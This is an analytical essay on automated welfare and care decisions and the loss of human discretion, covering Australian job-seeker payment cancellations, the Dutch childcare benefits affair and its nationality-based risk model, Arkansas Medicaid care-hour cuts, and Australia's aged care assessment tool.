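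Going by the same figures, the missing discretion probably affected many more people than the 964. If Services Australia upheld 73 per cent of the reported failures, it confirmed about 13,300, and only 985 ended in cancellation under section 42AF(2). Most of the others were presumably first or second failures, for which the penalty is losing one or two weeks' payment. The amendment had made those reductions discretionary too, but DEWR did not pause them until March 2025, eight months after it paused cancellations.

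The second report also gives a reason not to expect too much from restoring human choice, since an officer who knows little about a person may still cancel the wrong payments. In the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on whether people could speak up for themselves and were willing to tell a stranger about their circumstances. Providers' notes on these people were often minimal and generic. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the provider-run service.

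The Ombudsman also criticised the compensation process as unfair because DEWR left people to gather evidence about events up to three years old if they wanted to dispute a refusal or claim further losses. Some people might have lost their payments even if an officer had properly considered their circumstances, but the Ombudsman pointed out that this did not make the cancellations lawful.

In its budget update that month, the government set aside $44 million to repair the framework. Most of it was for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026), an Australian news site. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) promised that somebody would consider matters such as the risk of homelessness and experience of domestic violence before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment for such failures. It also promised to remove automated decision-making "where required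 by law", which leaves open how much the law requires.

Section 42AF(2) is still not in use. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's Secretary, Duggan, expected the remaining penalties to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once the department has safeguards in place. The powers to suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work and to cancel payments under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR consulted the public on a draft Digital Protections Framework in September, more than four years after Parliament required one, and is still considering the responses.

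The return of section 42AM matters more in numbers than anything that happened under section 42AF(2). *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) says that this kind of rule produced more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. The software had also started the four-week countdown too early. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) cites an estimate that this error exposed about 310,000 people to cancellation before their time was up. Correct code could fix the error because it involved a deadline and no discretion, but would not have been enough for section 42AF(2), which called for a judgement about each person.

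The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart the penalties. They argued that DEWR had left legal questions unresolved, including whether a computer may exercise a discretion at all. That question applies well beyond this framework.

### Fettering and deeming

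Courts in Australia, Britain and other common-law countries do not allow officials to "fetter" a discretion by binding themselves in advance to use it in only one way. Parliament could have written "must" if it wanted the same result in every case. Australian legislation lets a court set aside a discretionary decision if the official followed a policy without regard to the merits of the particular case.

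The rule allows policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a British ministry had discretion to give companies grants for new equipment, and had decided not to pay for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The ministry refused it a grant for them, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that a large authority could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

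By that standard, Services Australia could lawfully have adopted a policy of normally cancelling payments after a third failure, as long as an officer considered whether the person's circumstances called for a different decision. The agencies' conduct was worse than following a policy too rigidly, because nobody knew there was a choice to make.

A separate question is whether a computer's output counts as an official decision. Many Australian statutes include a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat the output as the decision of a named official. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which are then treated as the Secretary's own. This makes the Secretary responsible for the decisions, but it can't make up for a failure to consider someone's circumstances. The Ombudsman found the cancellations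 unlawful even though section 6A was in force.

The Federal Court considered what happens without such a provision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered details into a template, which produced a letter offering a payout figure of about $839,000 and stating that this included interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official had never reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal meaning of a decision had to reflect how government now worked, with automated systems already deciding cases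 in bulk.

Requiring a mental process allowed the tax office to disown its own letter in this case, even though the requirement may sound like a protection for the citizen. Kerr would have held the office to what it had told the taxpayer. A deeming provision can also bind an agency in this way, so there is a good case for having one even if officials should make the discretionary decisions themselves.

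Neither *Pintarich* nor section 6A settles whether software can lawfully exercise a discretion. Section 6A does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions, so an agency could argue that Parliament has allowed software to make them. In guidance quoted in the first report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman says that the courts have not clearly decided whether every discretion must be exercised by a person, and advises agencies to avoid automating discretionary decisions until they have independent legal advice.

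Germany has a clearer rule. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is the limited room that German courts allow authorities in applying certain vague terms, such as a candidate's suitability for a post. Section 35a therefore requires a person to take part where a statute says "may".

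Section 35a might not have protected the Australian job seekers, however, because it prohibits only full automation. An Australian officer took part in every case by deciding whether there was an excuse. An agency could have argued that this made the decision only partly automated, even though no person had chosen the penalty. A better rule would require a person to make the particular choice that the statute leaves open. Section 35a also applies less widely than it first appears to, because it is an ordinary statute and a more specific law can depart from it. German social benefits come under a separate provision that allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and that provision does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

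### Putting part of a discretion into code

A strict ban has a drawback, because some of what a good officer would do with a discretion is predictable. If nearly every officer would spare the person who arrived a few hours late, DEWR could program the software not to cancel payments when a provider records attendance on the same day. It could do the same for people with a recorded risk of homelessness. Job seekers would keep the predictability and equal treatment that automation offers. *British Oxygen* supports this approach, since it allows an authority to settle common cases by rule. Even a crude list of exceptions would have spared some of the 964 people whose payments the software cancelled without any consideration of their circumstances.

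The 2022 amendment did not say which circumstances officers should weigh, and no list could cover every case in which a penalty is "not the appropriate response". The software would also have only the information that somebody had entered. In the third quarter of 2024, Services Australia found that 51 per cent of the people whose capability it assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in about 60 per cent of those findings, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before. A file may therefore contain no reason for leniency only because nobody has asked the person about their circumstances.

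This objection applies much more strongly to cancelling a person's payment than to sparing them a penalty. If software spares someone because of a recorded fact, missing information does little harm, and the government loses at most a few weeks' benefit if the fact is wrong. But if software cancels a payment because it found no such fact, gaps in the file count against the person. DEWR could therefore let software decide not to penalise someone, but leave every penalty to an officer who has spoken to that person. Some people might learn to exploit the automatic exceptions, such as by always turning up late in the day, but the department could narrow an exception if that became common.

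Conventional software also cannot satisfy Lord Reid's condition, because it cannot listen to someone with something new to say. An AI agent could at least ask, though it may not be lawful for the agent to make the choice.

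## Officials present but without room to decide: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials read parents' files themselves and decided whether to cut or stop their benefits. They took part in every such decision, but for most of the 2010s they had no choice about how much to reclaim. The tax authority and the highest court for these cases both read the law as requiring full repayment, so a parent who could not prove the last few hundred euros of a year's childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. This differs from the Australian case, where officials had a choice in law but their software prevented them from using it.

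### Losing a year's benefit over a small shortfall

The Netherlands has paid working parents a childcare allowance since 2005. The tax authority's Benefits department pays it in advance, based on the parents' income and expected childcare costs. Parents pay the rest of the costs, called the personal contribution. After the year ends, the department sets the final entitlement and reclaims any excess. In 2019 the average recipient had childcare costs of €6,500, of which the allowance covered €4,700, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). In that review, the Raad van State (Council of State) examined the part played in the affair by its own judicial division, the highest court for disputes about the allowance.

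In the early years the department concentrated on paying benefits. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report on parliament's first inquiry, found that until 2011 the department's computer system was so poor that it could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. Before 2012 the department also paid the money to parents, who were supposed to pass it on to the childminder, and many kept no record of doing so. There was also real abuse. Some people gave their login details to agencies that applied in their names and left them unable to account for the money. When the department began checking systematically after 2009, parents could receive repayment demands for several years at once, which might total tens of thousands of euros.

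An advisory committee later called the department's method the "all or nothing" approach. Parents who could not show that they had paid all of a year's childcare costs were entitled to nothing for that year and had to repay every advance. An error on one week's timesheet or a missing signature on a contract could have the same result.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), the decision that replaced this approach with a proportional one, contains an example that can be worked out under both rules:

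- Childcare costs for the year: €10,000
- Advance: €9,000, or 90% of the costs
- Amount the parent paid to the childcare organisation: €9,500
- Recovery under "all or nothing": the entitlement is zero, so €9,000
- Recovery under the proportional rule: the entitlement is 90% × €9,500 = €8,550, so €9,000 − €8,550 = €450

Under either rule, the parent owes the childcare organisation €500. But under the old rule, the parent also had to pay back €9,000 that they had already spent on childcare.

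The department applied the old rule to much smaller shortfalls. One family could prove that they had paid €11,775.56 of their €11,891 in costs for 2013. The department set their allowance for the year at zero over the remaining €115.44, less than 1 per cent of the total. The court overturned that decision in April 2019 because the shortfall was so small, but it left the general rule in place for another six months.

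### How the law came to leave no choice

In 2004, while parliament was considering the statute that governs this and three other benefits, the Raad van State's advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused. According to the House of Representatives' summary, the cabinet argued that the department would be paying so many benefits that it had to operate like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt its work. Members of parliament proposed amendments to add a clause, but the House voted them down.

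The "all or nothing" approach resulted partly from how the department read the Childcare Act, not only from the lack of a hardship clause. The Act made the allowance depend on income and childcare costs, but it did not specify what should happen to parents who could prove only part of those costs. The department read it as giving them no entitlement at all. Section 26 of the general benefits statute made a parent liable for the whole of any sum the department reclaimed, but did not determine how large that sum should be. Combined with the department's reading of the Act, section 26 turned a small gap in the evidence into a debt for the entire year's allowance.

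Dutch administrative law also has a general rule that a decision may not harm a person out of proportion to its purpose, but the rule requires officials to weigh interests only as far as a more specific statute leaves them room. The court held that the benefits statutes left none, so caseworkers could not consider proportionality when they set or reclaimed an allowance, and neither could judges.

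In 2011 and 2012, the court had accepted the department's reading in cases where parents could prove nothing or almost nothing, including one where they could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. A strict rule looked reasonable for such cases, but from late 2012 the court applied it to parents who had proved much more. By the late 2010s it was upholding demands for thousands of euros from parents who could not account for a few hundred. The Raad van State wrote that the court had trapped itself.

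The department defended the rule as a deterrent. It argued that if parents who overstated their costs stood to lose only the excess, they might as well take the chance that nobody would check. The argument has some force, and the court accepted part of it even when it abandoned the rule. But a fine for deliberate overstatement would also deter people, without taking back money that had gone to a childminder. The department also objected to forgiving small gaps, such as by treating 95 per cent as full payment. It said any threshold would be arbitrary and parents might adapt to it, though its own rule also set a threshold, at 100 per cent with an exception for rounding differences.

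Some judges disagreed at the time. The district court in Rotterdam was already making proportional decisions, and it wrote to the higher court to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court never answered it or addressed its arguments in its rulings. Some judges and lawyers at the higher court found it difficult to voice discontent with individual outcomes because colleagues put so much weight on treating all cases alike. From 2015, the higher court steered about a hundred cases towards settlements. The Raad van State concluded that these settlements gave the families a fair result but probably delayed a general solution.

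The judges also saw little of what happened after they ruled, because a different court dealt with debt collection. When they asked about the consequences for a family, the department's representatives assured them that parents could get an affordable payment plan, unless the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In practice, the department left out some of a family's other debts when it calculated what the family could afford.

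On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position in two rulings, although Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions. The judges now read the Childcare Act as allowing the department to base the allowance on whatever part of the costs a parent had paid. Because the Act gave the department this discretion, the general rule on proportionality applied. The department therefore had to weigh the parents' interests both when it set the allowance and, as Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) discuss in their note on the second ruling, when it reclaimed money. The new approach applied to more than trivial errors. In one of the cases, the parents had received €15,937 in each of two years and could not account for €2,174.30 of it in the first year and €8,016 in the second.

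Caseworkers thus gained discretion even though the wording of the statute had not changed. Most legal scholars who have since commented think the court's first reading was wrong, though a minority defend it. The strict reading of section 26 has more support than the reading of the Childcare Act. Van Ettekoven, the president of the court's judicial division, attributed the original ruling to the text of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time, but called the ruling unfortunate in retrospect. The court apologised in 2021 for not changing course sooner.

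It is unclear whether the department could have ended the approach by itself. S.E. Zijlstra, a law professor who analysed the case law for the House of Representatives, thought it possible but unlikely that the court would have adopted a milder reading earlier if the department had argued for one. Instead, the department went to court to get its hard line confirmed.

### What officials could still decide

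Officials had no discretion to reduce a debt, but they still decided whom to suspect, how closely to examine a parent's papers and whether to blame the parent for an error. They often made these decisions harshly.

In 2013 the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed housing and healthcare benefits from false addresses. The junior finance minister and senior tax officials then told the department's staff to crack down harder on fraud. The department received €25 million for extra checks and, until 2019, had to earn this back every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A caseworker who accepted a late receipt therefore made the target harder to reach.

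A new anti-fraud team was supposed to pursue people who organised fraud on a large scale. But when it suspected a childminding agency, the department stopped the allowance of all the agency's clients, sometimes without warning and before anyone had looked at an individual parent. In one case, known as CAF 11, the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the department had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. In March of that year, the court had ruled in a case from the same group that the department broke the rules on suspending payments. No statute required officials to treat these families as a group, so the lack of discretion in the benefits law cannot explain what happened to them.

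Officials also decided whether a debt resulted from malice or gross negligence. Parents given that label could not have a personal payment plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, which would be €375 a month for the family in the ministry's example. If parents could not pay, the department could seize their car or force the sale of their home. The inquiry found that officials applied the label far too readily.

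These findings suggest that a hardship clause alone would have helped less than it might seem. Officials who saw a missing signature as a sign of fraud and had a savings target to meet would probably have found few parents who deserved an exception. For example, the department already accepted that it need not reclaim an allowance over a rounding difference, but it argued that the family's €115.44 shortfall did not count as one.

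### How the risk model chose files

In an October 2021 report, Amnesty International attributed discrimination in the affair to unregulated algorithms. Members of parliament then demanded to see the model, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explained how it had worked.

The department used the model from April 2013 to November 2019 for the childcare allowance and, separately, for housing benefit. Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten applications scored below 0.2. The department sent caseworkers the applications with the highest scores, as many as they had time to check.

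The model was trained on thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. It compared the applications on characteristics such as income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare, and gave more weight to the characteristics that best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. Parents who paid a small personal contribution, for instance, often scored high because caseworkers had found more errors in their applications. The size of the contribution depends on income, so this also directed the checks towards poorer families. The department later added the results from applications the model had selected to the training data, along with some randomly picked applications.

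One characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and those without Dutch nationality got a higher score. The department had included nationality partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because its staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. As the model received more correct applications from foreigners, nationality lost most of its weight. The department removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019.

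The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the department could have assessed applications in less intrusive ways. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, the tax authority should also have deleted its records of Dutch people's second nationalities in January 2014, but kept and used them.

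Caseworkers did not see a file's score or know why the model had selected it. They checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. Hiding the score probably gave some protection against automation bias, because caseworkers could not defer to a high number. But it also meant that they could not challenge the reasons for selecting a file. The ministry admitted that the department had evaluated the model's technical performance but had not thought enough about its purpose or its overall results. When officials examined the thousand highest childcare scores in late 2019, they found too many single parents, foreigners and families with incomes below €20,000.

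### Was it an algorithm scandal?

The model mattered because a check could be expensive even for an honest family. A new applicant might wait months for the first payment, and if a caseworker found a small error, the strict rule could turn it into a large debt. Suppose two parents have both failed to pay €500, as in the ministry's example, and the department checks only one of them. The check costs that parent €9,000 under the old rule and €450 under the new one. Discriminatory selection is wrong under either rule, but in this example the "all or nothing" approach made it 20 times as expensive for the parent.

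A government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for the childcare allowance. Caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected, the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair. The model did not necessarily cause their losses, since the department could also have pursued these people in other ways.

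Parliament's second inquiry, reported in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the department had not corrected the model for bias, had used indicators without statistical relevance, and had spread unlawfully processed data and risk scores. In its view, the model led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people.

There is stronger evidence that the harshness came from sources other than the model. The court accepted the "all or nothing" approach in 2011, two years before the department first used the model. The model scored applications during the year, but it did not decide entitlement and played no part in the checks after a year had ended. The anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups because officials suspected their childminding agencies.

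The 2024 study also tested whether caseworkers treated the model's selections more harshly than other files. Staff who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 1,200 of them, along with 1,200 files that the department had selected in other ways. Two outside professors checked the method. The study found no sign of harsher treatment. In the childcare files, 221 parents selected by the model had not fully answered a request for information, and 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, 14 of 197 such parents got one. Most of these parents in both groups got no reminder, so they could lose money after a single unanswered letter, much as people did under Robodebt.

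This comparison is limited because the housing files were a poor match and the childcare comparison group consisted of people with large allowances, whom the department also considered high-risk. The researchers also did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone. The study can therefore show that the model's cases received the department's usual treatment, but not that this treatment was fair or that the selection was harmless.

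The affair was therefore mainly a scandal of law and administration, in which an algorithm helped to decide who suffered. If the department had chosen the same number of files at random, it would still have ruined families over small errors, but fewer of them would have been poor or foreign. A proportional rule would have greatly reduced families' losses, though the department would still have discriminated if it had used the same model. The first parliamentary inquiry blamed the legislature, the administration and the courts, and concluded that "for years, parents never had a chance". It can be a poor guide to the algorithm's role because its terms of reference excluded risk profiles that used nationality.

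### Redress and the new hardship clauses

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By then it had pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family (DutchNews, 2021). Money could not repair all of the damage, since hundreds of children had been removed from their homes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024). In February 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) described one couple still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

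In October 2021 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an opinion on the legal protection of Dutch citizens. By then the Dutch parliament had added to the benefits statute the safeguards it had rejected in 2004. The new article 13b requires the department to weigh interests and avoid disproportionate results, which gives caseworkers discretion in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. Parliament also added a general hardship clause and a specific one for the childcare allowance.

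There is little evidence of how much difference the clauses have made. The Raad van State observed in 2021 that the department had become more lenient, including about old debts, and that the court had dealt with only nine childcare allowance cases in 2020. But by then the 2019 rulings had ended the main dispute, and the department had moved staff from checking applications to clearing a backlog of objections and complaints.

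Whether caseworkers use the clauses will also depend on how much they know about a family. A caseworker cannot tell from a contract with a missing signature that the parent is about to lose her home. Caseworkers had tried to phone the parent, or a third party such as the childcare organisation, in only 140 of the 1,200 files the model had selected.

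## Removing the power to override: care assessments in Australia and Arkansas

Dutch caseworkers mostly judged families from paperwork. Home care assessors often visit the older and disabled people they assess, see how they get out of a chair and ask who cooks their dinner, so they are better placed to notice a bad result. Arkansas in 2016 and Australia in November 2025 kept assessors to gather information but took away their power to override the system's result. Australia later let assessors escalate some cases to someone with more authority, but the software still set the funding.

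### Arkansas: from 56 hours of care to 32

In Arkansas, Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans on low incomes) pays for attendants who help disabled and older people at home with washing, dressing and meals. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person, went through a long questionnaire and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of help to allow each week. The state's Department of Human Services then gave that decision to an algorithm, though nurses still asked the questions.

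Lecher's 2018 article in The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, describes how this affected Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet. She had been getting 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 a nurse visited, typed Dobbs's answers into a computer and told her she would now get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved.

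The algorithm used Resource Utilization Groups, a classification that health researchers had developed to group people by how much care they use. It works like a flow chart with 23 end points. It checks first for intensive treatments, such as a ventilator, and then for other conditions, and puts the person in the first broad category that fits. It then divides each category by how much help people need with a few basic activities, such as eating or moving from a bed to a chair. Arkansas assigned a fixed number of weekly hours to each end point, or tier. About 60 of the nurse's answers could affect the result, and a small change in them could move someone to a tier with far fewer hours. Some people gained hours under the new system and others lost them.

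Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation exposed mistakes in the software. According to Lecher, the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. Other bad results occurred without a coding error. For example, one assessor accurately recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

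An override would have helped in all of these cases. A nurse who could see that Dobbs needed more than 32 hours could have restored the lost hours without knowing anything about the code, and a series of overrides for people with cerebral palsy would have shown the department where to look for the fault. However, nobody seems to have measured how accurate the nurses' allowances were, and the state reasonably worried that two nurses might give the same person different hours.

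The courts ruled against the department over how it had introduced and explained the algorithm. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the department's letters had not explained clearly enough why people were losing hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm on the people who had sued, because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. A county judge made the ban permanent in 2018. None of these rulings gave nurses a right to override the algorithm. A state could have announced its algorithm properly and explained each cut while still leaving nurses unable to correct it. Arkansas moved to another standardised assessment in 2019.

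### How Australia's assessment tool works

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for nursing, personal care, cleaning and similar help so that older people can stay at home. It began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. Applicants for the funding must have an assessment based on the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing developed after a royal commission into aged care. The assessors work for organisations whose five-year contracts total $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

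An assessor visits or phones the person and asks about their health, mobility, memory and daily life. The questions change depending on the answers. If an answer suggests a particular problem, the assessor uses one or more of 11 clinical tools within the questionnaire. For example, the de Morton Mobility Index tests physical movement, and the General Practitioner Assessment of Cognition tests memory and thinking. Other tools include a separate cognitive test for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and scales for incontinence and depression.

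Two algorithms then process the answers. The first assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, which ranged from about $11,000 to about $78,000 a year when the programme began. The second assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money, so someone with a suitable funding level can still wait too long because of a low priority. The department says the tool is not artificial intelligence, and the Audit Office calls it a rules-based algorithm.

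Finally, an official called an assessment delegate approves the result. In law the delegate makes the decision, but according to an internal email of 14 October 2025 in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the delegate must follow the method that the rules prescribe. The minister responsible for aged care, Sam Rae, has cited this sequence to defend the tool. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that he argued that a qualified person still spends "many hours" on the assessment, that the automated part only applies rules that must be the same for everyone, and that a delegate signs off the result.

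Rae is right that people still investigate the facts. The tool depends on that investigation and its method is written into the rules, so it is only loosely comparable to Robodebt, although a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel has compared the two. But Australia's assessors can no longer decide how much care the facts call for, or make an exception when the standard answer is wrong, because the delegate has to accept the algorithm's level.

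### How the override disappeared

Assessors had expected to keep the power to override the tool. HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025) describes official guidance from May 2025 that told them they could accept or adjust the tool's results and add their own recommendations. The software had buttons for doing so.

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, about a year after that decision the department was telling assessors that they could adjust results.

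On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme started, the department planned to email a new edition of the assessment manual to its assessment workforce. The email said the manual would "clarify" when assessors could override the tool. They could still override it to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a permanent place in a care home, but not to change someone's ongoing level of home support. The email's example of a prohibited change was a move from level 3 to level 4, which was worth nearly $8,000 a year.

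The assessors' software still had the button, but the department told them in its manual that the law did not allow them to use it for this purpose. Fixing the software would therefore not help unless the law also changed. The job seekers' officers had the opposite problem, because their software prevented a choice that the law allowed.

Rae has said that claims of a removed override rest on a "misunderstanding". This is hard to reconcile with the May guidance or the evidence given to the Senate. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions. Advisers had also understood that every assessor would be a clinician and would meet the person face to face, but Pearls and Irritations' *If Support at Home is the answer, what is the problem?* (2026) reports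 that the government required neither when it invited organisations to bid for the work. The government thus relaxed the requirements for assessors while making the result depend entirely on the answers they collected.

### What the 22,000 trials tested

Opponents of the tool say the government introduced it without a trial, while the department says it held 22,000 trials. Both statements have some basis, because the trials tested the questions but not the decisions.

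For three months from April 2023, assessors used the new questionnaire and completed 22,002 assessments. The department wanted the data to design the funding levels, and it then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to say whether the data were good enough for that purpose. The firm expected the data to be a rich source, but it did not examine the classification model and asked the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

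Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It advised that such a system should run for a while without affecting anybody's funding. It did not review whether the tool would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department can therefore cite the review as evidence that it collected useful data, but not as support for removing the override.

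The review also found gaps in the data. Assessors used the two incontinence scales and the depression scale in fewer than 3 per cent of assessments, or at most about 660 people for each, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. They hardly used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. This gap is worrying because some of the most serious complaints concern dementia. HelloCare reports that the tool rated a woman as having no impairment although she had vascular dementia and other illnesses and needed care around the clock. Her case does not prove that limited trial data caused the error, because the department later had far more data and somebody might have entered her answers wrongly.

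The most direct test would have been to give a sample of completed cases to independent clinicians, ask them what support each person needed, and compare their answers with the algorithm's. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that nobody had done this when the independent senator David Pocock questioned officials. The test would be fairly cheap, and good results would help the department.

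Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises two further objections. The first is that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tools are combined. Whether they compound depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. If it adds them together, errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, but if one low score rules a person out of a higher level, a single error can decide the case. The second, more serious objection is that no studies show how well these assessments predict which services people later use or what happens to them. Experts used people's assessment answers to score what support they would need, so an algorithm that reproduced those scores perfectly could still repeat the experts' mistakes.

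### Complaints and changed decisions

In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao reports 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao calls this a nearly sixfold rise, but the newer figure covers less than a year. In the statement *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, opposition member of parliament David Batt says the 989 requests came in five months, which would make the monthly rate about 14 times as high as before. If they came in the seven months to the start of June, the rate was about ten times as high.

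This shows that far more people were unhappy with their results, but not necessarily that the algorithm was wrong more often than assessors had been. The programme was new, its eight levels gave people more to dispute, and newspapers were reporting bad decisions. On the other hand, most people who get a poor result never ask for a review, particularly if they are frail or have dementia.

The outcomes are more informative. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests:

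| Outcome | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |

When reviewers did decide whether the original result was right, they changed it in 132 of 224 cases, or 59 per cent. That is a high rate, though people with strong cases were probably the most likely to persist. The figures do not show why the results were changed. If the reviewers had to follow the same rules as the delegates, they were probably correcting facts an assessor had recorded, and the decisions they affirmed would include the errors caused by the algorithm's own rules.

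The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed wrong results on what assessors enter. Incorrect entries must cause some wrong results, but a rule-based system can also produce a wrong result from correct answers if it gives an answer too little weight or omits an important question. The department's explanation leaves out that possibility and makes assessors answerable for results they have no power to change.

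The priority algorithm has also caused harm that people noticed only case by case. It repeatedly gave people with motor neurone disease too low a priority, even though the disease can progress very quickly. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. The correction was sensible, but it came seven months after the tool became mandatory and covered only one disease. An assessor with the power to override the algorithm could have moved the first such patient up the queue on the day of the visit.

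SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* reports that the system rated John Wilson, a 91-year-old man with sepsis, as low priority, and that he died before his funding arrived. His daughter, who had worked in intensive care for 28 years, found the system bewildering. His death alone can't show that a person would have rated him higher, or that faster funding would have saved him. Older Australians also faced long waits before the tool became mandatory. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting to be assessed, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

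### The Ombudsman's report and the department's case

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), calling human oversight, transparency and review essential to protecting older people. At Senate hearings in June, officials said the government would spend $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*.

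EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even if they judged it clinically inappropriate. The public also could not find out how particular answers led to particular results, which made the tool a "technological black box". The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

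The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. They should be able to, since anyone with the complete rules of a rule-based system and a person's answers can work out that person's level by hand.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence that people had no adequate way to correct an error, but not that errors were common. The Ombudsman could recommend an override without knowing the error rate, because a system that decides how much care hundreds of thousands of people receive will certainly make some mistakes.

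The department argues first that aged care funding is limited, so if assessors could raise people's levels whenever they saw fit, others would wait longer or get less. Assessors meet the person they are assessing but not the others in the queue, which gives them a reason to be generous. A standard method gives people with the same recorded needs the same level wherever they live. The department also points to its 22,000 trials and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to change the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

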